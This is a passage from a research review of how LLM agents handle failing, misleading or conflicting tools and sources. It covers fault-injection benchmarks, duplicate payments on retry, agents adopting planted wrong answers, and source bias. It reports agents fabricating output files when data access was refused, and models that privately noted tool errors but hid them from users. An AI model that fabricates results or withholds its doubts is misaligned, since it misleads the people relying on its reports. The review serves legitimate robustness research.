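The way tools are described in relation to one another also affects how many an agent calls. Ye built two further sets of tools, one for diagnosing faults in online services and one for cloud storage, and presented the groups in each set either as rival providers that could each do the job or as complementary parts of a single service. In 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs, agents called fewer groups per turn when the groups were presented as rivals. With the storage tools, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five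 groups to calling 1.15 on average. Gemini went from 3.5 groups to 1.2, but mostly chose a group that didn't work. In the complementary version, the descriptions stated that agents needed all the groups for a complete view, so an agent that called every group was following instructions, regardless of its accuracy score.

All the tools in these tests are simulated, and a group that is not the working one fails on every call. A single failure therefore proves that something has changed, and the best policy is to switch at once. Real services sometimes drop a request even when they are working normally, so an agent that followed Ye's instruction exactly would abandon a good provider after one bad connection. Deciding how many failures should trigger a switch requires the statistical methods described in a later section.

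Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, test models in a grid game where moves fail at random and the failure rate changes during play. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models won between 26% and 50% of their games, depending on the size of the grid. But the game also hides some of its rules and distorts what the models see, so these scores do not show how well the models tracked the failure rate.

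### Retry, switch or stop

Much of the research on tool failure is about how agents respond to a single visible error. The usual method is fault injection, in which the tester breaks tools on purpose. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) puts a program between the agent and its tools. For each call, the program randomly lets the call through, returns an error such as a timeout, or runs the tool and damages its answer. In the medium setting, 17.5% of calls return an error or a damaged answer.

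In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Agents with a simple loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents that also wrote reflections on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, a difference that could be chance. Gupta names rate limits, where a provider refuses calls that come too fast, as the most harmful fault. Agents completed 93.75% of tasks with rate limits alone and 98.75% with timeouts alone, a gap of four runs with 80 runs of each. The paper's headline drop, from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the tasks, not from broken tools.

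*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers more current evidence from ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task comes in a clean version and four broken ones, in which the fault is either visible or hidden in a normal-looking answer (covered in the next section), and either disappears after one call or is permanent. The benchmark breaks a tool that the agent is sure to need and gives every model the same faulty response. An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route around a permanent one, or stops and reports the problem when no other route exists.

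Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were warned in their instructions that tools might fail. On average, they recovered from 81.4% of visible temporary faults but only 38.1% of visible permanent ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, recovered from 53.1% of the permanent faults. Current models are evidently much better at retrying a call than at abandoning a broken tool and planning around it. Performance under faults was best on tasks where another tool or short sequence could directly replace the broken one, and it fell again when the possible workarounds became long and numerous.

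Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompting only partly solves the problem, which understates their results for temporary faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the fault-free tasks. With a visible temporary fault, it completed 49.0% under ordinary instructions and 75.5% with the few-sentence warning. The warning helped much less with permanent faults, raising the success rate from 27.0% to 39.5%.

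Other benchmarks use different obstacles. In *CostBench* (2025), the agent has several equivalent routes with different costs, and events block some of them partway through the task. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) is closer to Ye's test because a tool works early in a task and then breaks.

An agent's response also depends on where the error message appears. A model reads a series of messages labelled by source, such as the user or a tool. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested six small and mid-sized open models. When a temporary error was left in the tool's message, where it normally appears, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. When the researchers deleted the failed exchange and restated the error in the user's message, the same five almost always took the right next step on temporary and correctable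 errors.

However, the change made Llama-3.1-8B, the sixth model, keep calling tools after errors that no retry could fix, such as a refusal of access. Ordering it not to call any tool again failed in all 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed exchange stayed in the record and a new user message followed it. Woo and colleagues built that arrangement, with a sentence of advice on what to do, into the software that runs the model. Success on ToolMaze's visible faults rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

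They also ran a coding agent, with each of two Qwen3 models, on six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. Without the added message, the agent wrote a file of results in five of the twelve runs, which it must have made up because it had no data. With the message, it reported the problem in all twelve. The sample is tiny, but it shows that an agent can turn a visible error into a wrong answer that the user cannot recognise.

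### A payment that may already have gone through

Retrying is the right response to most temporary errors in these benchmarks, but not to a timed-out booking or payment that may already have gone through, because the retry could duplicate it. ReliabilityBench cannot test for this, since its injected timeouts return the error without running the tool.

Suppose an agent is buying an €80 ferry ticket. The payment service charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it sends the request again, the user pays €160.

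*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* proposes wrapping the tool in a layer of ordinary software that checks before it retries.

1. After the timeout, the wrapper waits briefly and looks up whether the service has a completed €80 charge for this booking. Looking something up changes nothing, so the wrapper can safely repeat it.
2. If the charge is there, the wrapper reports success and sends nothing more.
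3. If the charge is definitely absent, it sends the payment again.
4. If the answer is unclear, it waits and looks again, and it reports failure when it runs out of attempts.

The check has to cover a record's amount and status as well as its existence, because a service may create a booking and then fail before completing it. Somebody therefore has to write a suitable check for each kind of action.

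Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 ticket payments time out but 70 of them went through. An agent that always retries charges 70 people twice, while one that never retries leaves 30 tickets unpaid. An agent that checks whether each payment went through before retrying avoids both problems if the check is always right. But many services take a moment to show a new record. If one in ten of the completed payments is not visible yet, the agent will charge seven people twice.

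An idempotency key deals with these last cases. The wrapper attaches this code to the original request and to every retry, and a service that has already processed a request with that code does not carry it out again. The wrapper computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. Two passengers who want identical tickets within the same slot could therefore end up with the same key, and the service would then wrongly drop the second purchase. Not all services support such keys.

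The experiment behind the proposal used simulated tools and one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs per setting. The tasks were to send a new customer exactly one welcome message and to record an invoice, with no actual payments. When faults were frequent, duplicates occurred in 72% of runs of the message task without the wrapper and 20% with it, and in 76% and 20% of runs of the invoice task. The comparison favors the wrapper because the agent without it was told to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. The paper reports a significant reduction in every setting, but the published p-values support this in only four of six. In a separate run, a version that checked and never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of cases, compared with 28% for the full method and 42% for blind retrying, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

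This limits how far anyone should push agents to retry. Woo and colleagues found ways to make models retry much more readily, but they warn that advice to retry suits only calls that change nothing, calls known to be safe to repeat, and systems that filter out duplicates.

Having equivalent tools makes the problem worse, because the natural response to a timeout is to try another provider. A second ticket seller has no record of what happened at the first, and an idempotency key used with one won't prevent a duplicate order at the other. An agent can switch providers immediately after a failed search, but after a timed-out purchase it should find out what the first seller did, or cancel the order there, before buying elsewhere.

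## What do agents do with plausible wrong answers from tools?

A tool can return a plausible wrong answer, such as last winter's timetable, without an error message. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 language models accept such answers.

### Three tools with planted errors

The researchers let each tool run normally and then changed the part of its result that mattered.

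- **Web search:** The models answered 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results so that a fixed wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. In the subtle version, that answer had once been true or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor.
- **Sub-agent:** This is a second language model that does part of the work and reports back. It summarised papers and novels in five sentences, one of which now made a false claim about the document.
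- **Code executor:** This tool runs programs that the model writes, here to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of planted errors reaching the agent that appear in its final answer. Adoption isn't necessarily a mistake, since people give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know. The override rate therefore counts adoption only on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the averages for subtle errors.

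| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models adopted cruder planted errors less often. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers in 36.9% of cases, and answers that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, in 12.6%.

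Models adopted 56.3% of the code executor's wrong numbers when the sign was right, but only 14.7% when it was reversed. They also adopted far fewer errors in addition (13.0%) than in logarithms (57.1%), so they seem to catch mistakes that a rough estimate would reveal. Adoption rates for individual models ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

The search test is harsher than one with a single bad web page. Every relevant result supported the same wrong answer, even in further searches, so an agent that looked again found apparent confirmation. The faulty code executor was easier to expose. It multiplied every number it printed by the same factor, so an agent could have detected the fault by running a calculation with a known answer, such as 1 + 1.

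The instructions told the models to use the code executor, which may also have made them more likely to adopt its wrong answers. When the user supplied the same wrong numbers, the adoption rate for six of the models fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, although those runs also gave the models no tool to call. With search results, the adoption rate was about the same whether the user or a tool supplied them.

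Yang and colleagues ran a smaller search test on four stronger models, with 90 questions and one run each. Adoption was 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is too small to rank the four models (Sonnet 5's override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%), but it shows that the problem is not limited to small models.

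Errors accumulate when a task needs several tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching value in a table and calculate with it. They solved over 98% of the tasks when the tools worked. When both tools in a pair returned subtle errors, accuracy fell to 19.8% for search and the code executor and 26.2% for the sub-agent and the code executor. Override rates in these tasks ranged from 48% to 66%.

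The highest override rate, 91.9%, came from a misleading sub-agent report on multiple-choice questions about long documents. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the correct answers that the report displaced were probably lucky guesses. Without the report, the models answered only 40.3% of questions correctly on average, and a model guessing blindly among four options would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of the questions.

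### Doubts that never reach the user

Some models passed on a wrong answer even though their reasoning mentioned a problem with it. Yang and colleagues searched for doubts in the reasoning of two Qwen3 models, which write it out in full. The smaller model adopted a wrong number from the code executor in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned some conflict in 87.9% of those runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%, but it warned the user in none of them. The larger model adopted a wrong number in 173 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned some conflict in 96.0% and contained the correct value in 64.2%, but it warned the user in only 12 runs. In the search test, the two models noted a conflict in about half of the runs where they adopted the planted answer, and warned the user once in 1,401 runs.

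Across all 14 models, 4.2% of final answers that passed on a planted error included a warning. Without Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned in about half of such search runs, the figure was 1.5%. Muse's results suggest that leaving out the warning is avoidable. The required format doesn't explain the lack of warnings, since models had to end with a one-line answer but could write anything before it.

The share of doubts is probably somewhat too high, because the automatic judge also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of the GPT and Gemini models' reasoning, and often none at all, so the figures for these models are weak evidence of how often doubts appear in their full reasoning.

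Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations of three open models (the numbers a network computes as it processes text), recorded just after the code executor returned its first result. The classifier separated correct results from wrong ones that the model went on to accept, scoring at least 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information about the error, even though the models still accepted the wrong results. The classifier had seen only this kind of error and might not recognise others, such as an outdated timetable.

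### When is it rational to believe the tool?

Suppose the model would answer X from its own knowledge and the tool returns Y. The model is right with probability a and the tool with probability r. Their errors are independent, and each spreads its errors evenly over the same k wrong answers. The disagreement could have arisen with the tool right or with the model right:

P(tool right, model says X) = r × (1 − a) / k

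P(model right, tool says Y) = a × (1 − r) / k.

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds for the tool's answer over the model's:

odds = r(1 − a) / (a(1 − r)).

Both answers may be wrong, but that doesn't change which is more likely to be right. Suppose the agent's own accuracy is a = 0.85, close to the models' average in arithmetic. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the odds that the tool is right rather than the agent are (0.95 × 0.15) / (0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 3.4, so the agent should take the tool's answer. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, the odds are (0.60 × 0.15) / (0.85 × 0.40) ≈ 0.26, so the agent should keep its own. Under these assumptions, the agent should use the answer from whichever is more often right, itself or the tool.

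By this standard, agents were often reasonable to accept the wrong answers in these experiments. A real code executor almost never gets arithmetic wrong, and the agent didn't know that somebody had tampered with this one. With r = 0.9999, the odds in the executor's favour exceed 1,700 to one. But this does not justify accepting "11" as a chancellor or a negative product of two positive numbers, because the agent can rule those out without knowing the right answer.

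The value of a should also fit the question, not just the model's average. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. With a = 0.99, a source that is right 95% of the time gets odds of only 0.19. Several models still switched their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results.

The formula fails in three situations that matter for choosing among tools. One is that wrong answers are rarely spread evenly. Let e(X) be the chance that the model, when wrong, says X, and f(Y) the chance that the tool, when wrong, says Y. The odds then become

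odds = [r(1 − a) / (a(1 − r))] × [e(X) / f(Y)].

If half of the ferry search's errors give last winter's time, and one in ten of the model's errors is X, the 3.4 falls to about 0.67. A good tool can therefore deserve less trust when its answer looks like a mistake it often makes.

The model's and the tool's errors may also be correlated, which mainly makes their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time, the tool is right 95% of the time, and each question has nine possible wrong answers. If their errors are independent, about one agreement in a thousand is false. If the model has learned the same wrong answer from the same page whenever the tool is wrong, they agree in 90% of all cases and share a wrong answer in 5%, so one agreement in eighteen is false.

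The formula fails against an adversary because r is no longer a fixed property of the tool. C could answer 95 of every 100 ferry questions correctly to build a good record, then give deliberately false answers to the five that earn it a commission, where r is zero. The adversary can also choose the wrong answer that the model is most likely to accept.

An agent needs some evidence of r and a before it can apply any of this, and that evidence may be scarce. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) describes an agent that sorted scientific papers by subject with help from a graph neural network, a program that predicts a paper's subject from its place in a citation network. When the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, its answers matched the program's in at least 97.6% of cases, although the program was right in only 30% to 71%, depending on the group of papers. In 83% of cases the agent made a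 single call and never requested the program's warning score.

Following the program was usually better than relying on the model alone, which scored between 16% and 42%. For papers cited mostly alongside others on the same subject, an agent that looked up the neighbours' subjects reached 81%, and the one using the program reached 71%. Wang and Vemuri treat the lookup as a better option that the agent left unused, but each agent had only one of the two tools. Their attempts to choose the better method for each paper produced no real gain overall. Choosing by the available signs of uncertainty could recover at most about a third of what a perfect choice would add.

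### Prompts, forced checks, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six models: weigh the tool's result against the model's own knowledge ("compare"), make a different follow-up check when the two conflict ("verify"), and report conflicts to the user ("disclose").

| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code | Accuracy with correct search results | Accuracy with correct sub-agent reports |
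|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% | 66.4% |

The instruction to compare lowered adoption of wrong answers most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models reject correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with unmanipulated search results dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. The instruction to verify barely reduced accuracy, which makes it the better default. Its effect on search was small, but the follow-up searches returned the same planted answer, so models had little chance to detect the error. Verification might have been much more useful with a second provider that returned unmanipulated results.

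Access to good evidence also affects how well checks work in two other experiments. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) corrupted one tool result in each of 31 mathematics problems. Accuracy on the corrupted problems was 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models reached 100% when the software made them reconsider every answer before submitting it. When a checking tool was optional, they scored between 79% and 85%, largely because they seldom called it. They used one version of the tool in 7 of 54 runs and the other in 19 of 55.

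A forced check therefore looks better than an optional one, but the experiment made recovery easy. Only one call per problem was corrupted, so a model that repeated that call got the true value, and the problems were simple enough to solve without tools.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested agents on questions about small data tables, where altered tool results lowered success by 26 to 39 percentage points. To test whether an instruction to verify was what helped, it used a better control, in which agents repeated the task without being told to check anything. Repeating the task recovered much of the loss when only the first result was false. When later results could be false too, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking them.

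Reliability labels move the models surprisingly little. Yang and colleagues attached a rating to every altered search result and told six models to take it into account. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "low", 74.9% with "high" and 75.4% with no label. A numerical rating of 0.10 still left it at 71.5%. If that number is the chance that a result is right, and the model alone is right about 53% of the time, the odds are roughly ten to one against the search result. The models adjusted in the right direction but by nowhere near enough. (Labels naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, had similarly small effects; the next section takes up preferences among sources.)

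Further training did not solve the problem either. The most consistent method, direct preference optimisation, shows the model pairs of responses to the same wrong result and trains it to prefer the response that doesn't adopt it. This lowered adoption in all three models tested, but the largest reduction was only 4.7 percentage points, for Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy on correct results also fell by 1.7 points. Training on examples of successful runs raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12.1 points. Each training set held only a few hundred examples, which is too few to conclude that training can't work.

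Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. Yang and colleagues took the average difference between activations after wrong and correct tool results and added it at various strengths. On 100 arithmetic problems, mild steering reduced how often Qwen3-30B adopted wrong results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when the tool was wrong from 23% to 29%. The strongest steering cut adoption to 3%, but it also cut accuracy with a working tool from 100% to 10%. Rejecting a wrong result doesn't give the model the right answer, and in Gemma-4-31B even mild steering lowered accuracy when the tool was wrong, from 17% to 7%.

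### When having no tool is better

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does worse when its tool returns misleading evidence than when it returns nothing. They kept the instructions, permitted actions and number of steps the same, and changed only whether each call returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. With no evidence, the agent had to answer from the model's own knowledge.

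The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages; FEVER, in which the agent decides whether evidence supports a claim; and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems for which the agent had a calculator. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The last column of the table shows the share of tasks in which the tool can mislead the agent before the agent would score higher on average without it. This share is (C − N) / (C − M), where C, N and M are the scores with correct, no and misleading feedback.

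| Task and model | Correct | None | Misleading | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

Misleading feedback was worse than no feedback in every case. GPT-4o, which knew the most, had the least to gain from the tool and the most to lose, so it should stop using a bad search service much sooner than Llama should. These models are old, and the exact thresholds for stopping would differ for current ones.

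The misleading results in the table came from irrelevant passages or from a calculator that was about 10% off. When Zhang and colleagues instead used wrong pages on a related topic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still far below the 22.3 it scored without evidence. It scored 39.1 when only the first search returned misleading results and later ones worked, so the harm comes mainly from tools that repeatedly return misleading results.

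Some of the damage may come from the agent failing to stop searching, as well as from accepting false evidence. When the passages were irrelevant, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, so it probably kept searching in many runs until it had no steps left. If so, a rule that made the agent answer from its own knowledge after a few useless searches could recover part of the loss.

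Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the problem with a filter. For each search, it drew two results independently and compared their sets of words, A and B:

overlap = (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B).

If the overlap was below 0.5, the agent received a message that there were no results. At corruption rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, this filter kept every false result from Qwen2.5-7B but raised the model's score by only 0.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points. It lowered Llama's score by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points. A warning to be sceptical did about as well for Qwen and better for Llama, with gains between 1.4 and 5.7 points.

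When the filter rejects a bad result, the agent has to answer without evidence, and Llama scored only 2.9 that way. Qwen's results also depended on whether it could answer without evidence. With half of the results corrupted, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 26.7 percentage points on questions it could answer without evidence and lowered it by 2.9 points on the rest, though the loss could be chance. The filter also discarded good evidence. At 30% corruption, it accepted 527 of 1,043 results (51%), close to the 49% of cases in which both draws would be correct, so it apparently rejected a correct result whenever the other draw was false.

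The filter's perfect record also depends on false results differing from one another. A search provider with an outdated timetable would return the same wrong page twice, and the page would pass the filter. An agent that keeps notes might then store the wrong departure time for future trips.

The model's own memory is a poor fallback because it is unlikely to contain this Sunday's ferry timetable. If the agent distrusts A's answer and also queries B, it may get two different departure times with no obvious way to choose between them.

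## Which source do agents believe when sources disagree?

An agent that calls one tool sees only that tool's answer, but a single web search may return ten pages. If one page lists the last Sunday ferry at 18:40 and another lists it at 17:10, the agent needs a reason to believe one over the other.

An agent may believe one source over another because of the kind of source it is. A harbour authority's website, for example, seems a better guide to departures than an anonymous post, even to someone who has never seen either before. The agent may also go by a source's record, such as 95 right answers out of the last 100 checked. An agent can see the kind of source immediately, but even an official site can be out of date. A record describes the particular source, but somebody has to collect it and check the answers. Language models respond to the kind of source but make little use of a reliability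 rating attached to a search result.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each question came with two tables about the same fictional person, organisation or event. The tables gave different but equally plausible values for one detail, such as a date of birth, so the models couldn't know the answer. Each table carried the name of an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user.

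The researchers showed all 7,440 pairs in both orders to control for position. They also asked each question without naming any sources and measured the change:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources. If that rises to 60% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

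Eleven of the 13 models preferred institutions (governments and newspapers) to individuals (private people and social media users). Governments ranked first overall and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice beside one government table, preference shifted towards the user's answer by an average of 30 points, and all the models favoured it. The shift was 34 points when two different users each supplied a copy, but only 6 points when a single table carried both users' names, which left the government ahead. Two users supported the answer in both of these cases, so the larger shift came mainly from repeating the text. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the ranking.

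The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and none of them is recent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. Both findings can be true, because a repetition can count for less than a new message and still change a close decision.

### Familiar names in real searches

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on real websites. The agents received 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers, searched the web, and chose from up to ten results at a time.

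Models may choose a site more often because its items are better, so the researchers compared items from different sites that met the same user requirements. An automatic judge that couldn't see the sites' names determined which requirements each item met. The researchers also rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

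In some pairs, one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the agent chose exactly one of the two, it typically chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. The rate was 19% when both sites were neutral, and 2% when the worse item came from the avoided site and the better one from the preferred site.

The judge could have missed other differences between the items, so the researchers also swapped the displayed site names while keeping the titles and descriptions the same. In shopping, an item's selection rate was 19.2 to 64.7 percentage points higher under a preferred site's name, depending on the model. The increase was 8.8 to 21.4 points for academic papers and 2.5 to 24.1 for accommodation, where three of the 12 differences were not statistically significant.

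Part of the preference comes from guesses about missing information. When a page gave no price, some agents assumed that the preferred shop would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products lowered the preferred shop's share in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points, although Qwen3.5-27B still chose it in 93.6% of cases. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the share by 7.4 to 22.5 points, but this may not be true of the shop.

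Further training worked better on three small models. They initially chose Amazon in 54% to 63% of comparisons between equally suitable products. After training on examples in which Amazon had the better product half of the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. When Amazon had the better product in 80% of the training examples, they chose it at least 78% of the time, even though the test products were still equally suitable. A model can therefore learn to prefer a shop by name because its products were usually better in training, and keep preferring it when they are no better than the alternatives.

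*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' preferences for sources depend on the topic. The researchers attached different source names to items with the same content. Agents preferred the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons of papers on health and medicine, but in only 19% of comparisons of papers on computer vision. This is sensible, since a medical journal is a poor guide to computer vision.

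The results of their news experiment are more worrying. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles it chose, and telling it not to favour any outlet had little effect or strengthened the preference. Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them in newer versions of Qwen and Llama, so these preferences may persist as models become more capable.

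### One planted page among thousands

An agent can check a doubtful page against the other search results. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether agents do this in four artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total. The articles described invented events, and several truthful articles supported each right answer. In the manipulated condition, the researchers added one false but plausible article to a web of about 4,000 and placed it at the top of the first ten search results.

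With the planted article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents had up to 100 rounds of tool calls, but GPT-5 averaged 6.61 calls with the article and 6.45 without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People who used the same search system answered 98% of questions correctly without the article and 93% with it, although this was a small sample from one of the four webs.

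In this experiment, a few more searches would have found the correct information, unlike in tests that alter every search result. The experiment used old models and tested the planted page only as the top result, so it doesn't show how often a current agent would believe a planted page lower in the results.

The form of a page also affects whether agents believe it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of research agent and model. On average, they adopted false conclusions in 61.0% of cases when the misleading material looked like an academic paper and in 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. The gap between high-authority and low-authority sources was smaller (61.0% against 46.2%).

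Precise numbers have a similar effect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In one scenario, the dissenting source reported a margin of error far too narrow for its sample. Every model caught this flaw at least 95% of the time when reviewing the claim alone. But in the chats, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

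Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting agents to check the numbers only makes them more sceptical across the board, whether or not the numbers are valid. That fits GPT-5.4 but understates the result for Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting source), the prompt lowered Opus's score from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid.

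### Three pages, one press release

Checking whether pages agree would have exposed the planted article in the artificial webs, but on the real web several pages may share one origin. Suppose a ferry company announces in a press release that the last Sunday boat leaves at 18:40, and three news sites reprint the release. The harbour authority, which keeps its own record of departures, lists 17:10. Three pages support 18:40 and one supports 17:10, but each time has only one independent source because the three news sites all copied the same release.

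To see how much this matters, assume that one of the two times is right, that neither is more likely at the outset, and that an independent source is right with probability r. Each independent report then multiplies the odds in favour of its time by r / (1 − r). With r = 0.8 the factor is 4. An agent that treats all four pages as independent calculates

odds for 18:40 = (4 × 4 × 4) / 4 = 16,

or a probability of 94%. The reprints add nothing, because the news sites would have printed 18:40 whether or not it was true. The correct odds are 4 / 4 = 1, or 50%.

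Suppose the harbour's records are right 95% of the time, which gives them a factor of 19. Counting pages still gives odds of 64 / 19 ≈ 3.4 to one in favour of 18:40. Counting origins gives odds of 4 / 19 ≈ 0.21 to one, so the probability of 18:40 is about 17%.

Many pages fall between a pure copy and an independent report. If a news site reprints the release unchecked with probability c, and otherwise finds out the time for itself, its page multiplies the odds by

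[c + (1 − c)r] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − r)].

With r = 0.8, the factor is 4 for a site that always checks, 1.5 for one that checks half the time, and 1 for one that never checks.

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that could have been matches. Most of the copies the paper classified were news-agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner, and only a few were press releases.

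Asking more agents doesn't help if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed still accepted rumours more than half the time after a majority vote. A judge with access to the original material did not bring the rate below half either.

### Provenance, deduplication and borrowed names

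One remedy is to tell the model where each page's content came from. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people. The table gives the share that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three copies, with a table of origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
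| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and phi4 made little use of either kind of provenance. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones. Its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%, because three copies of one story provide only as much evidence as one report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) similarly reports that an instruction about copies can make a model give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy.

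Deduplication avoids relying on the model's judgement of provenance. Ordinary software groups articles that copy one another and shows the model only the earliest from each group. Matching the wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints in tests by Metales and colleagues, but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second check therefore compares details:

novelty = (details in the later article that are missing from the earlier one) / (all details in the later article).

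The software measures a later article's novelty as the share of its details (names, dates, figures and quotations) that do not appear in the earlier one. If eight of ten details appear in the earlier article, the novelty is 0.2. The software treats anything below 0.4 as a copy. This check caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

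The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used both checks. Without deduplication, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With deduplication, it accepted 9% of those spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by reworded copies, and 34% of those spread by reworded copies that added invented details. Its acceptance rate for true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

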